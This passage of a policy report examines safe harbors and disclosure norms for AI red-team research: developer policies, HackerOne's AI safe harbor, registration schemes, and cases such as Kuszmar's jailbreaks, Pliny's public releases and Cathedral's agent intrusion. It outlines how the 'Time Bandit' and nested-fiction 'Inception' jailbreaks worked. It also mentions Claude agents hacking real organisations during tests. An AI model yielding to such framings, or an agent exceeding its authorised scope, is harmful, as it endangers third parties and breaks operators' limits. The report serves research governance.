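| Midjourney | None found | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No formal promise, but allows adversarial tests if reported | No | No | No |

A safe harbor limited to security research covers research on conventional flaws, such as a way into another person's account. It generally does not cover jailbreaks or tests of whether a model will write hate speech, which were the kinds of research most likely to breach the usage policies.

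Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a company embarrassed by a finding would judge the person who found it. Cohere's simpler approach allowed adversarial attacks on its model as long as the tester immediately reported any forbidden output and used it only to document the attack responsibly.

Having an appeals process did not guarantee much. Midjourney had one, and it was also the company that suspended the most researchers.

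OpenAI's entry in the table would have been weaker a few months earlier. After reading a draft of the paper, the company extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous.

### What each side would promise

Longpre and colleagues drafted template commitments for developers to adopt. Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would not threaten or sue anyone whose good-faith research followed its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the hacking statute, bring no claim for circumventing digital locks, and waive any terms of service that conflicted with the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith.

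The technical safe harbor is a weaker promise, because the developer commits only to "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts. Some details are stronger: the developer could not restrict research on the grounds that it was bad for business, and it would have to run an access programme with independent review, offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspended, and reinstate people it had penalised for good-faith work.

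In return, the researcher would test only the systems the policy covers and report flaws promptly. She would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if releasing them would be illegal. She would not disrupt the service or deliberately open other people's data. If a flaw exposed such data, she would stop, report it and delete her copies.

These duties come almost unchanged from ordinary security research. The main change is in what the researcher may look for. Longpre and colleagues wanted both safe harbors to cover any behaviour that a usage policy forbids, including biased or abusive output. They also wanted someone other than the developer to help decide what counts as good faith, which they considered the most important condition of the legal safe harbor.

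### Letting other institutions vouch for researchers

A developer that agrees not to ban researchers needs a way to recognise them. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities, nonprofits and government bodies do much of the vetting. Each institution would receive its own access keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the model. It would decide which of its researchers could use them and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as a go-between for researchers who wanted data on Meta's social media users.

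To start with, they proposed that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing and data with researchers, help choose the institutions. Otherwise a developer might pick a few friendly partners and leave out its critics.

They also sketched a process for individual accounts:

1. Before testing, the researcher registers her name, access key, institution, timetable and the forbidden topics she plans to study.
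2. If the developer's monitoring flags her account, staff check for a registration. If there is none, they can suspend her.
3. If there is one, they check whether the institution is a recognised one, whether the flagged requests fit the plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules.
4. If they still have concerns, they can suspend the account, but they must contact her institution or supervisor and explain why.
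5. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision within about 30 days.

Registration helps distinguish genuine researchers from impostors because it requires evidence that researchers can provide easily and impostors only with much more difficulty. A doctoral student studying jailbreaks already has a supervisor and a research plan, while a fraudster would have to invent both and then keep his requests within that plan. The institution also has reason to be careful about whom it endorses, since it would share the blame for misuse.

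The weakness of vouching is that many good researchers have no institution. Southen, the paper's most detailed example of an unfair ban, was an independent artist, so he would apparently have failed the check for a recognised institution. The appeals process would have helped him only if the developer opened it to people without an institution. Vouching reduces false acceptances partly by rejecting outsiders, who most need the protection of a technical safe harbor.

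### HackerOne's standard promise

Bug bounty platforms can spread a safe harbor faster than individual negotiations can, because thousands of programmes can adopt the same text. HackerOne has had a standard safe harbor for ordinary security research since 2022. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced one for AI research, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor.

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* makes three commitments. It waives, on a limited basis, any terms that would interfere with good-faith AI research. It will not sue or report the researchers, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else takes legal action against them, it will say on request that the research was in good faith, as far as it has the information to do so.

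HackerOne defines good faith more broadly than the Justice Department does. It drops the word "solely" and adds any "unintended outcome" of an AI system, so research on biased mortgage advice should qualify.

HackerOne's examples of conduct that may not be in good faith also include withholding a finding until the company pays, taking sensitive data, and copying an AI system to build a competing product. The last example probably covers a rival who uses model extraction to build a copy, but someone who uses the same queries to recover part of a model's structure and show that it leaks could still qualify as acting in good faith.

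The promise covers only research "reported to us", so a person who publishes a jailbreak without telling the company cannot rely on it. It also covers only systems the company owns or controls. If an airline adopts the statement for a customer-service chatbot that runs on another developer's model, it can permit tests of its own software, but it cannot waive the model developer's terms. A jailbreak may well test both the software and the model.

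The statement includes no explicit promise to leave accounts open. The exemption from the terms of service removes the most obvious ground for a ban, and a company that banned someone for exempted research would violate the spirit of the promise. But companies often reserve the right to close accounts for other reasons, or for none. HackerOne has adopted most of the 2024 proposal's legal protections but not its technical ones.

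HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies, advises that no organisation should decide alone whether research was in good faith. The company and the researcher should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. The guide also says a company shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively after a disagreement. This is better than letting the company decide alone, but HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute if the two sides also disagree about best practice.

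The guide lists the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* and the earlier safe harbor proposal by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre among the recommendations behind the AI statement. New programmes get HackerOne's older safe harbor by default, but they get the AI version only if their owners select it. A badge then appears on the programme's page.

HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the AI safe harbor. Its announcement ends with a list of the company's customers in general, including Anthropic and General Motors. The AI safe harbor field was blank in Anthropic's public programme record of May 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to CyberScoop's request for comment on the launch.

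### How common these promises are

Piao, Li and Woods made the broadest count in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). They took 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine categories of AI. For each company, they searched its website, the main bounty platforms and the files in which websites publish security contacts.

A review of 264 companies found no way to report a flaw at 96 of them, or 36%. The other 168 had policies, though some consisted of little more than an email address. Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities, which is 18% of all 264 and 29% of those with a policy.

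The study found that jailbreaks were eligible in 3 of the 11 cases (27%) where a policy mentioned them. Across the whole sample, about 1% of companies expressly accepted jailbreak reports.

Legal safe harbors were more common. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor section in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the rest. In total, roughly 54 companies, or a fifth of the sample, had one. The count may be slightly low, because the researchers identified these sections mainly by their headings and could have missed promises made elsewhere. They also could not examine private programmes.

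A company can exclude jailbreaks from its bug bounty without forbidding them. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI did not pay for jailbreaks but promised a safe harbor for research on "model issues" that followed the policy. "Out of scope" can mean that the company won't pay, that it wants the report sent elsewhere, or that it has not authorized the test at all. Researchers need to know which meaning applies, but many policies don't make this clear.

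In the policies that Piao and colleagues sampled, companies gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks and similar problems. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI argued that such problems cannot be fixed directly.

These are sensible reasons not to pay a bounty for every clever prompt, but much weaker reasons to withhold a safe harbor, since a company can permit testing without paying for each report. Google's point about the user's own session doesn't hold for jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons, since these endanger other people.

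### What the large developers promise now

Anthropic's wording on good faith has changed little since the 2024 comparison. The company still reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, but promises to generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules. Its public bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but asks people to email reports of them.

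Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research if it decides that the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow the policy, but it makes no promise about accounts. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as research "in accordance with" a policy devoted to infrastructure and code. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, raises the same doubt because it excludes adversarial testing of models from the vulnerabilities it covers but welcomes reports of jailbreaks.

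Anthropic's May 2026 policy requires testers to create their accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne username to the requests they send. Anthropic could use these labels to avoid banning testers by mistake, although it doesn't commit to doing so. The company can change the policy at any time, but the old version still applies to flaws disclosed before the change. A researcher who has found a flaw but not yet reported it may therefore lose protection she was counting on.

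Anthropic also has separate routes for the most serious jailbreaks. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats, and the company runs a universal jailbreak bounty program that researchers must apply to join.

OpenAI has likewise separated model safety from ordinary security. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March that pays for reports of certain kinds of AI misuse, such as hidden text that reliably hijacks a user's AI agent. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy.

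The Safety Bug Bounty also covers ways to evade account suspensions and bans. A banned researcher who gets back in through a new account might therefore have found something OpenAI would pay for, but reporting it would reveal that she had evaded the ban. In the launch announcement, OpenAI does not promise to leave testers' accounts open. OpenAI's 2024 rules include a safe harbor for model research that, if still in force, is more generous on jailbreaks than Anthropic's.

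Google has relied partly on exceptions in its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. According to the company's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, these exceptions cover educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, and let journalists, academics and security researchers report problems through ordinary product feedback as well as the bounty programme. Such exceptions can protect an independent researcher who has never joined a bounty programme, but only if the company accepts her description of her purpose.

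Piao and colleagues classed nine companies, including Microsoft and Meta, as active supporters of AI vulnerability reports in 2025. Microsoft had published a table for rating the severity of AI flaws, and Meta excluded some problems because nobody could reproduce them consistently. This kind of support makes it easier to submit a useful report, but a researcher can't tell from it whether the company will close her account for the jailbreak that produced the report.

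The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on bans. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models that pose systemic risks, and not to retaliate against them, by legal or technical means, for testing the models or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or make threats, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

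This amounts to both kinds of safe harbor, but for a limited group. The developer selects the evaluators under criteria it publishes, so the commitment does not clearly protect an outsider who buys a subscription and starts testing. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### Whether attackers could use the promise as cover

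The obvious objection to these promises is that attackers would claim their protection too. A fraudster caught using a jailbreak to write scam emails could say he was testing the developer's safeguards.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor protects conduct, whatever a person calls himself, and that the conduct can be examined afterwards. The fraudster would have to show that he reported the jailbreak promptly, kept the details confidential and harmed nobody, which he could not do if he had sent the emails. They cite a 2022 argument by Abdo and colleagues, about social media research, that a safe harbor with conditions like these enables no more malicious use than having none.

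For lawsuits, this reply seems right. The developer gives up no claim against people who break the conditions, and the threat of a lawsuit probably did little to deter anonymous criminals anyway. Judging good faith afterwards is a more serious problem for honest researchers, who have to start work without knowing how they will be judged. Sole discretion makes this worse, because a researcher who expects her findings to embarrass the developer cannot put much trust in a promise when the developer alone decides whether she qualifies for it.

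Judging conduct afterwards works less well for bans, because a developer has to decide whether to leave an account open while requests are still arriving, and it cannot take back output the user has already received. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing researchers from malicious actors is the main challenge for a technical safe harbor, so they propose registration and appeals.

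If an impostor registers successfully, the exemption granted in advance lets them keep using the model. An appeal is safer because the account stays closed until someone reviews the case, but a genuine researcher may lose a month of work.

Whether a developer suspends an account before investigating should therefore depend on what the researcher is studying. For research on bias or flattery, the developer could reasonably leave a registered account active and investigate only if something looked wrong. For universal jailbreaks that unlock help with biological weapons, it could suspend the account first and promise a quick, independent appeal. The appeal would still give the researcher some protection, and someone seeking a weapon would gain no extra time with the model by claiming to be a researcher.

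Refusing any technical safe harbor also improves security less than it might appear to. After a suspension, criminals can open new accounts under false names, often with stolen cards, while researchers who respect the rules are more likely to stop. Longpre and colleagues warn that this discourages well-meaning people from investigating flaws that malicious actors continue to exploit. They concede that the trade-off needs more empirical study. To measure it, developers would have to publish how many suspended accounts belonged to researchers and how many of those they restored.

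## What the handling of a finding shows about the finder

A safe harbor that judges conduct afterwards works only if researchers and attackers handle a flaw differently once they have found it. Suppose a researcher and a thief separately discover that a jailbreak makes a bank's chatbot reveal other customers' account records. The bank's logs look the same for both until the first record appears. After that, some of the researcher's choices would defeat the thief's purpose. If he told the bank, as she can without losing anything she wanted to keep, he would lose the flaw he hoped to profit from.

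Her report is therefore a costly signal, evidence that genuine researchers can produce with little sacrifice but impostors only with a great deal. Other parts of a disclosure fit that description less well.

### From the first leaked record to the published report

The amount of data someone opens is usually the earliest clue to their intent. One record is enough to show that a chatbot leaks data, and a second may rule out a fluke. Opening thousands more adds nothing to a report but gives a thief more to sell. A careful researcher may not need to open a stranger's record at all, because she can create two accounts and make the chatbot leak data from one to the other. Testing this way is a very good sign, because a thief has no use for data from his own accounts.

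If the jailbreak only makes a model write something new, there are no records to count, so the nearest equivalent is how far the person pursues the answer. To show that a chatbot will help make a nerve agent, a tester needs only enough of the reply to see that the model hasn't refused. Asking why a batch failed goes beyond testing the filter.

The time of the last request matters too. A few more attempts after the first success are normal, since the researcher has to write instructions that somebody else can follow. Continuing to read records after sending the report is much harder to explain. An AI agent can open hundreds of files while its operator is asleep, so the operator's instructions to it and any limits she set are better evidence of her intentions than the number of files it opened.

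The finder's choice of whom to tell first is probably the most informative one, provided she makes it freely. For example, a thief gives up nothing by telling a bank that he was only testing if the bank has already noticed the intrusion and closed the account. Some people who find a way past a model's safeguards take it straight to customers. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking actor known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. "Pentest" is short for penetration test, an authorised attack on a client's system, but the product's name doesn't show that its buyers have authorisation.

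The amount of detail in a publication is better evidence of the finder's care than of her motives. The bank's customers need to know that their records were exposed and what to do about it, but they don't need the prompt. A researcher who publishes it anyway may sincerely believe that openness makes people safer.

Waiting periods before publication also vary. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it receives a report. Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days after notifying the developer of a publicly available system, unless both agree to extend the period and the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw. The template safe harbor for AI research sets 90 days. Publishing on day 50 is therefore almost no evidence about a person's intent. Publishing on the first day calls for an explanation, though there may be a good one.

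The easiest way to interpret a request for money is to look at the order of events. A researcher who sends a bank the full details and then asks whether it pays bounties has nothing left to threaten it with. Someone who describes the flaw vaguely, names a price and mentions a journalist has kept the details as leverage.

### What a coordinator can vouch for

Most of this evidence is in private emails and server logs. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can make some of it public, as CERT/CC did with two jailbreaks that the researcher David Kuszmar reported.

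Kuszmar found the first, "Time Bandit", in ChatGPT in late 2024. The news site BleepingComputer reported at the time that he then spent weeks trying to report it. He approached OpenAI and several US government agencies without success, and didn't want to submit something so sensitive through an outside bounty platform. BleepingComputer eventually pointed him to CERT/CC, which reached OpenAI.

The jailbreak worked by confusing the model about the historical period under discussion and then moving gradually towards a forbidden subject. CERT/CC reproduced it several times in a row. ChatGPT removed the offending prompt and flagged it as a violation of the usage policy, but still answered it. One version worked without a login, so a developer trying to judge the user's identity or track record would have had no account to check.

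CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) appeared on 30 January 2025, 45 days after the centre notified OpenAI. It describes the method but contains no prompts that a reader could copy. It also credits Kuszmar, states that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, and quotes a company spokesperson thanking the finder. Anyone assessing Kuszmar's conduct can therefore check that OpenAI had the details before the public did and that a third party confirmed the flaw.

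"Inception" was a harder case because it worked on many models. It asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario, then a second one inside it where the safeguards supposedly don't apply. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A second jailbreak, reported by Jacob Liddle, affected seven of the eight. Nearly identical wording worked on all the affected services, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness.

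CERT/CC contacted the companies on the finders' behalf. It notified five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days' notice and X had 17. Microsoft's Copilot is on the list of affected services, but Microsoft is not listed among the companies notified.

The record is also less conclusive than the one for Time Bandit. CERT/CC does not mention reproducing either jailbreak. It reports that various vendors supplied statements and changed their services, but it prints only one statement, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek accepted that the example was a "traditional jailbreak attack" but denied that it was an architectural flaw or had leaked real internal information. It said the model had made up the supposed secrets. CERT/CC then recorded DeepSeek's status as "Not Affected",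 although it names DeepSeek among the services that the jailbreaks affect. It lists every other company, including Anthropic, as "Unknown".

So a coordinator can confirm the dates, who received the report and sometimes the flaw itself, but not what the finder did without its knowledge. Kuszmar could in principle have sold Inception to somebody in February and the record would look the same, though nothing suggests that he did.

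### The jailbreak that Anthropic marked "resolved"

Late in 2026, Kuszmar complained in *IEEE Spectrum* that Anthropic had failed to fix one of his findings. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of the complaint, reports that in July he and collaborators at Carnegie Mellon's CERT division had described seven ways to jailbreak large language models. The models gave out recipes for Molotov cocktails and methamphetamine, and advice on setting up a plant to enrich uranium for weapons. Two of the jailbreaks worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

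A few days before Anthropic's initial public offering, he tried Inception again, and the same prompts still worked on Claude. He says he wrote to the company and got no reply.

If the account is right, the failure is Anthropic's, but "resolved" could mean several things. The company may have closed the ticket without changing anything. It may have fixed the model it had at the time and lost the fix when it trained a newer one, which is easy to do if nobody retests old jailbreaks on new models. Or it may have decided that the problem was too minor to pursue. CERT/CC had called the two 2025 jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", and a recipe for a Molotov cocktail is not hard to find elsewhere. None of these explanations would excuse failing to answer the finder.

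Kuszmar argues that even a crude blacklist would have dealt with the prompts. That is probably true, but a blacklist would stop only his exact wording. Transluce takes a sensible precaution against this kind of repair. When it reports a flaw, it may withhold some of its attack strings and use them later to check whether the developer fixed the general problem or only the examples.

He also connects the episode to three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude agents hacked real organisations during the company's own tests. That link is much looser, because a user talking a chatbot out of its rules is a different kind of failure.

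Kuszmar's own conduct looks good in nearly every respect. He went to the developer, used a coordinator when he couldn't get through, and complained in public only after the company had declared the matter closed. The general method had also been public since April 2025, so the complaint probably gave attackers little new information. They did learn from it that an old technique was worth trying again, which is a real harm, but he had no obvious way to hold Anthropic to account without causing it.

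### Pliny the Liberator and the case for publishing everything

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker with a large following on X, skips most of this procedure. He often posts a working jailbreak within hours of a model's release, and keeps a collection of them that anyone can copy. In May 2024 he released a jailbroken version of ChatGPT called "Godmode" through OpenAI's store for customised chatbots. OpenAI removed it almost immediately for breaking its policies.

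His record is mixed when judged by the stages of a disclosure. He works from ordinary accounts, generally exposes nobody's personal data, and doesn't charge companies for silence. But he gives the public full details at the same moment he tells the developer.

Pliny's habit of publishing jailbreaks immediately is nonetheless evidence against one kind of bad intent. A criminal who depends on a jailbreak wants to hide it from the developer, and posting it where the developer's staff will read it is the quickest way to lose it. Immediate publication therefore suggests that Pliny isn't exploiting his findings in secret, but it doesn't stop other people from exploiting them before they are fixed. An observer could reasonably judge him dangerous without judging him malicious.

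Pliny has defended his approach by saying that safeguards are largely for show and that people should know what the models can really do. There are better arguments for full publication. Anyone can test a published prompt, but without one, outsiders have to weigh the finder's word against the company's. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026, Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Publication also puts pressure on slow companies and lets other developers test their own models against the same prompt. And a researcher who waits for a complete fix may never publish.

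However, anyone can use a published jailbreak before the developer has time to respond. Publication can't be reversed, and a prompt that transfers between models may keep working on those whose developers are slowest to fix it, or on downloaded models that nobody can patch. The argument for openness seems strong for jailbreaks that produce insults or recipes for drugs, but weak for a universal jailbreak that gives real help with biological weapons.

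Most researchers publish some of what they have. In 2023, a team from Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, found an automated way to generate strings of text that defeated chatbots' safeguards. The team published some of the strings and held back others to prevent widespread misuse, The New York Times (2023) reported. But it also released the code, which a competent programmer could use to make more. Withholding strings did keep out people who could only copy and paste, and other scientists could still check the result. CERT/CC's approach of describing the method without the prompts is a little more cautious.

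In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided not to release it. He referred to "model bans", probably meaning that in June the US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and Fable had become unavailable. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on an Axios report about the dispute, highlighted its suggestion that one way to resolve it was to make sure nobody could jailbreak the models, which may be impossible. In those circumstances, a spectacular public jailbreak could cause everyone to lose access to the model it worked on.

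If someone withholds a jailbreak to keep using a model they like, the decision is weaker evidence of a change of heart than it first appears. Observers can't distinguish this motive from a wish to protect the public from weapons, and they can't confirm that the jailbreak exists. Withholding it from the public counts as coordinated disclosure only if the developer gets the details. Otherwise, the finder has kept the jailbreak for private use, as someone who had always intended to misuse it would also do.

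### Cathedral inside Anthropic's business systems

The researchers in these cases mostly tested what a model would say. In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal business systems, and the two companies still disagree about whether Cathedral behaved properly.

Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, used AI agents to test Anthropic's defences and says they found a way in within 12 hours. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body once led by Elon Musk, had founded the company only months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic uses for sales, personnel and administration. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack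 messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirms the intrusion but describes it as limited. Its fullest account appears in the Chinese news site Ifeng's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which is based on *The Washington Post*'s coverage. Anthropic says that Cathedral spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside tools. The systems Cathedral reached held some business contacts and basic records of user accounts, but not customers' conversations with Claude, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or the models' parameters. Anthropic closed the route, informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix.

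Anthropic complains that Cathedral did not fully follow the bug bounty's rules, did not give a true account of everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. 凤凰网 does not identify the rule that Cathedral allegedly broke. Cathedral responds that it followed best practice in security research and kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

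A rule could have been at issue where suppliers' software was involved. Anthropic could give permission only for its own systems, so if the agents attacked a supplier's servers, Cathedral also needed the supplier's consent. If they only misused connections that Anthropic had set up badly, Anthropic's invitation might have been enough. Cathedral told the suppliers about the flaws afterwards, but that did not give it their permission.

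Cathedral's claim that it accessed the minimum amount of data is hard to accept or reject without a count. Salaries, transcripts and chat messages sound like a lot to read for a demonstration, but they could be one sample from each of several systems, opened to show how far the route led. Anthropic's logs and the records of Cathedral's agents should both contain the number of files, and publishing it would do more to settle the question than either company's descriptions.

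It is also unclear whether Cathedral would have stopped by itself, or how long the agents would have continued. "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," Anthropic said, adding that it cut off access the same day. The early detection makes the report a weaker signal, though only slightly if Cathedral didn't know that anyone had noticed.

Cathedral's conduct looks better in the later stages. It says it reported the flaws through Anthropic's programme earlier in October, before the story became public on the 26th. That wait was shorter than any of the usual periods, but those periods exist to allow time for repairs, and Anthropic had already closed the route. Cathedral has not named the suppliers or the flaws, and there are no reports that it asked Anthropic for money.

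Cathedral did have something to gain, since breaking into a famous AI company is excellent advertising for a security firm. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies have contracts with it. Its draft report circulated inside an administration that had fallen out with Anthropic earlier in the year over military and surveillance uses of Anthropic's models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to make the intrusion sound minor, so neither side's account of its severity deserves much weight. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the *Post*'s invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its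 suppliers better.

Cathedral's conduct looks like that of researchers seeking publicity, and very little like that of thieves. The complaint about incomplete reporting could change this judgement, because a company that has had intruders relies partly on their account to know which passwords to change and whom to warn. Overstating a finding's importance is ordinary salesmanship, but leaving out some of the intruder's actions deprives the victim of the main benefit of a friendly intrusion. If Anthropic can show discrepancies between the report and its own logs, that would be much stronger evidence against Cathedral than a breach of a technical rule. Anthropic would still need to rule out an innocent cause, since people who run AI agents may not know everything the agents did.

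Even neutral observers don't agree on what to call such people. A month earlier, a small Indian firm called Hacktron broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes Hacktron's staff as cybersecurity researchers, while 凤凰网 calls them hackers.

### Patient attackers and unanswered emails

An attacker who understands how others will judge him can imitate good conduct. Suppose a criminal has two ways to jailbreak a model. He reports the weaker one politely, waits 90 days, and perhaps collects a bounty and a public thank-you, all while he keeps using the other. Observers see a proper disclosure because he is misusing a flaw that nobody else knows about.

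How strongly a report shows the finder's good faith depends on what the finder gave up by making it. Reporting an ordinary software bug can mean giving up a great deal, since the patch destroys the exploit. A jailbreak may still work after it is reported, because the developer may block only the reported wording or change nothing at all. Good repairs therefore also make good faith harder to fake, since a malicious actor who reported a jailbreak would lose the use of it.

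Suppose one in 20 people who jailbreak a certain model means harm, and 60% of the researchers but only 3% of the attackers report what they find. Then only about one in 380 people who report is an attacker, so a report is excellent evidence of good faith. If attackers learn that reporting carries little risk and 30% of them start doing it, about one in 39 people who report is an attacker. Reporting is still evidence of good faith, but it is no longer strong enough to justify trusting someone with something dangerous.

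Silence is weak evidence that someone is an attacker. Under the original assumptions, about 11% of the people who report nothing are attackers. That is roughly double the starting rate, but the other 89% are researchers who were busy, couldn't find the form or feared a ban. A few may have signed confidentiality agreements. Transluce warns that when a developer gives it privileged access, such an agreement may prevent it from following its own disclosure policy.

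Early publication is just as ambiguous. A researcher who has written to a company four times without a reply may publish to warn users, but to outsiders her post looks like one from someone who never contacted the company. A careful organisation may also choose not to notify a developer. Transluce, for example, may give no notice to a company that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. In such cases, the lack of notice reflects the developer's conduct more than the finder's.

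An observer should therefore ask to see the correspondence before holding early publication against a finder. Dated emails show whether she tried to report the problem privately first, and a case opened with a coordinator is stronger evidence because she can't backdate it. The developer should have to produce its side of the correspondence too. If it received the report and did nothing for two months, it has little basis for complaining that she didn't wait longer.

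## Track records, reputation scores and invitations

Developers look at people's past work when they decide whose reports to read first and whom to invite to attack a safeguard. Good intent is harder to fake over twenty well-handled reports than in one. A criminal could report a weaker jailbreak and keep a better one for himself, but to build the longer record he would have to find twenty flaws and risk losing the use of all of them.

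Past work is much better evidence of competence than of honesty. This matters a good deal when a developer is choosing people to try to get advice on biological weapons out of a model, but hardly at all when it is sorting reports and mainly wants to know which are likely to be real.

### Credits, papers, employers and prizes

In ordinary security, the most widely recognised credential is a credit on a CVE. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVEs to security flaws that outsiders find in its products, but its policy covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. A jailbreak that gets a model to write something forbidden doesn't obviously do any of that, so an excellent jailbreaker may have no CVEs. CERT/CC gave David Kuszmar a comparable credit in its public notes on his two jailbreaks, but most jailbreaks never get such a note.

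Competition results show a researcher's ability under supervision, but they don't show what she would do with a jailbreak worth more than the prize. Her publications reveal more about her judgement, since readers can see which harmful outputs she printed and which she cut. Employment makes her accountable, because her employer knows her name and can dismiss her.

### How HackerOne scores a researcher

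Bug bounty platforms score researchers on their past reports. HackerOne's *Reputation* defines its score as a measure of how likely a person's finding is to be "immediately relevant and actionable". Everyone starts with 100 points and gains or loses some whenever a company closes one of their reports. A high score makes a researcher eligible for invitations to private programmes, and HackerOne limits how many reports a person can send when their score drops.

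Suppose a researcher has filed ten reports in the past year, with mixed results. The meanings of the outcomes come from HackerOne's *Report States*.

| Outcome | Points each | Her reports | Total | Counts towards Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved: a real flaw, now fixed | +7 | 4 | +28 | Yes |
| Duplicate of someone else's valid report, filed before the fix | +2 | 1 | +2 | No |
| Informative: true, but needs no action | 0 | 2 | 0 | No |
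| Not Applicable: no reproducible problem | −5 | 2 | −10 | Yes |
| Spam: no legitimate flaw, or an incomprehensible or abusive report | −10 | 1 | −10 | Yes |

These outcomes add 10 points and bring her to 110. Bounties add more, depending on how each payment compares with the programme's average. A bounty at least one standard deviation above average earns 50 points, and any other above-average bounty earns 25. A bounty up to one standard deviation below average earns 15, and anything lower earns 10. If her four resolved reports earned one bounty slightly above average, two slightly below and one far below, she gets 25 + 15 + 15 + 10 = 65 points, which brings her reputation to 175.

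That total rewards persistence, so HackerOne also publishes two averages, explained in *Signal & Impact*. Signal is the average number of points per report, leaving out bounties, duplicates, Informative reports and any the researcher closed herself. It ranges from −10 to 7. Seven of her reports count, so her Signal is (28 − 10 − 10) ÷ 7, or about 1.14. Impact is the average number of points per bounty, up to a maximum of 50. Hers is 65 ÷ 4, or about 16.

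Her Signal can determine whether anyone reads her next report. The Node.js project, which maintains a widely used system for running JavaScript, began requiring a Signal of at least 1.0 after it received more than 30 reports in a month. She just qualifies, but one more Not Applicable report would cut her Signal to 3 ÷ 8, or about 0.38, and she would have to contact the security team through a Slack channel instead. Her reputation would fall only from 175 to 170.

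HackerOne's scores mean little elsewhere. HackenProof, a rival platform, awards 10 to 100 points for a resolved report, depending on its severity, according to its *Points Guide*.

HackerOne awards points without considering how many customer records a researcher opened or whether she waited before publishing. A thief who reports only the flaws he has no use for could therefore have a perfect Signal score. The scores also miss much of the work on AI. Many bounty programs, including Anthropic's public one, exclude jailbreaks. Companies often close out-of-scope reports as Informative, which earns no points, so someone could submit ten excellent jailbreaks and still have no Signal score.

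### Reports that anyone can generate

A clear, detailed report used to be mild evidence of competence, because writing one took time and some understanding of the software. Language models have removed most of the need for either, as the maintainers of curl learned earlier than most.

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards since the project began paying bounties in 2019. For years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%.

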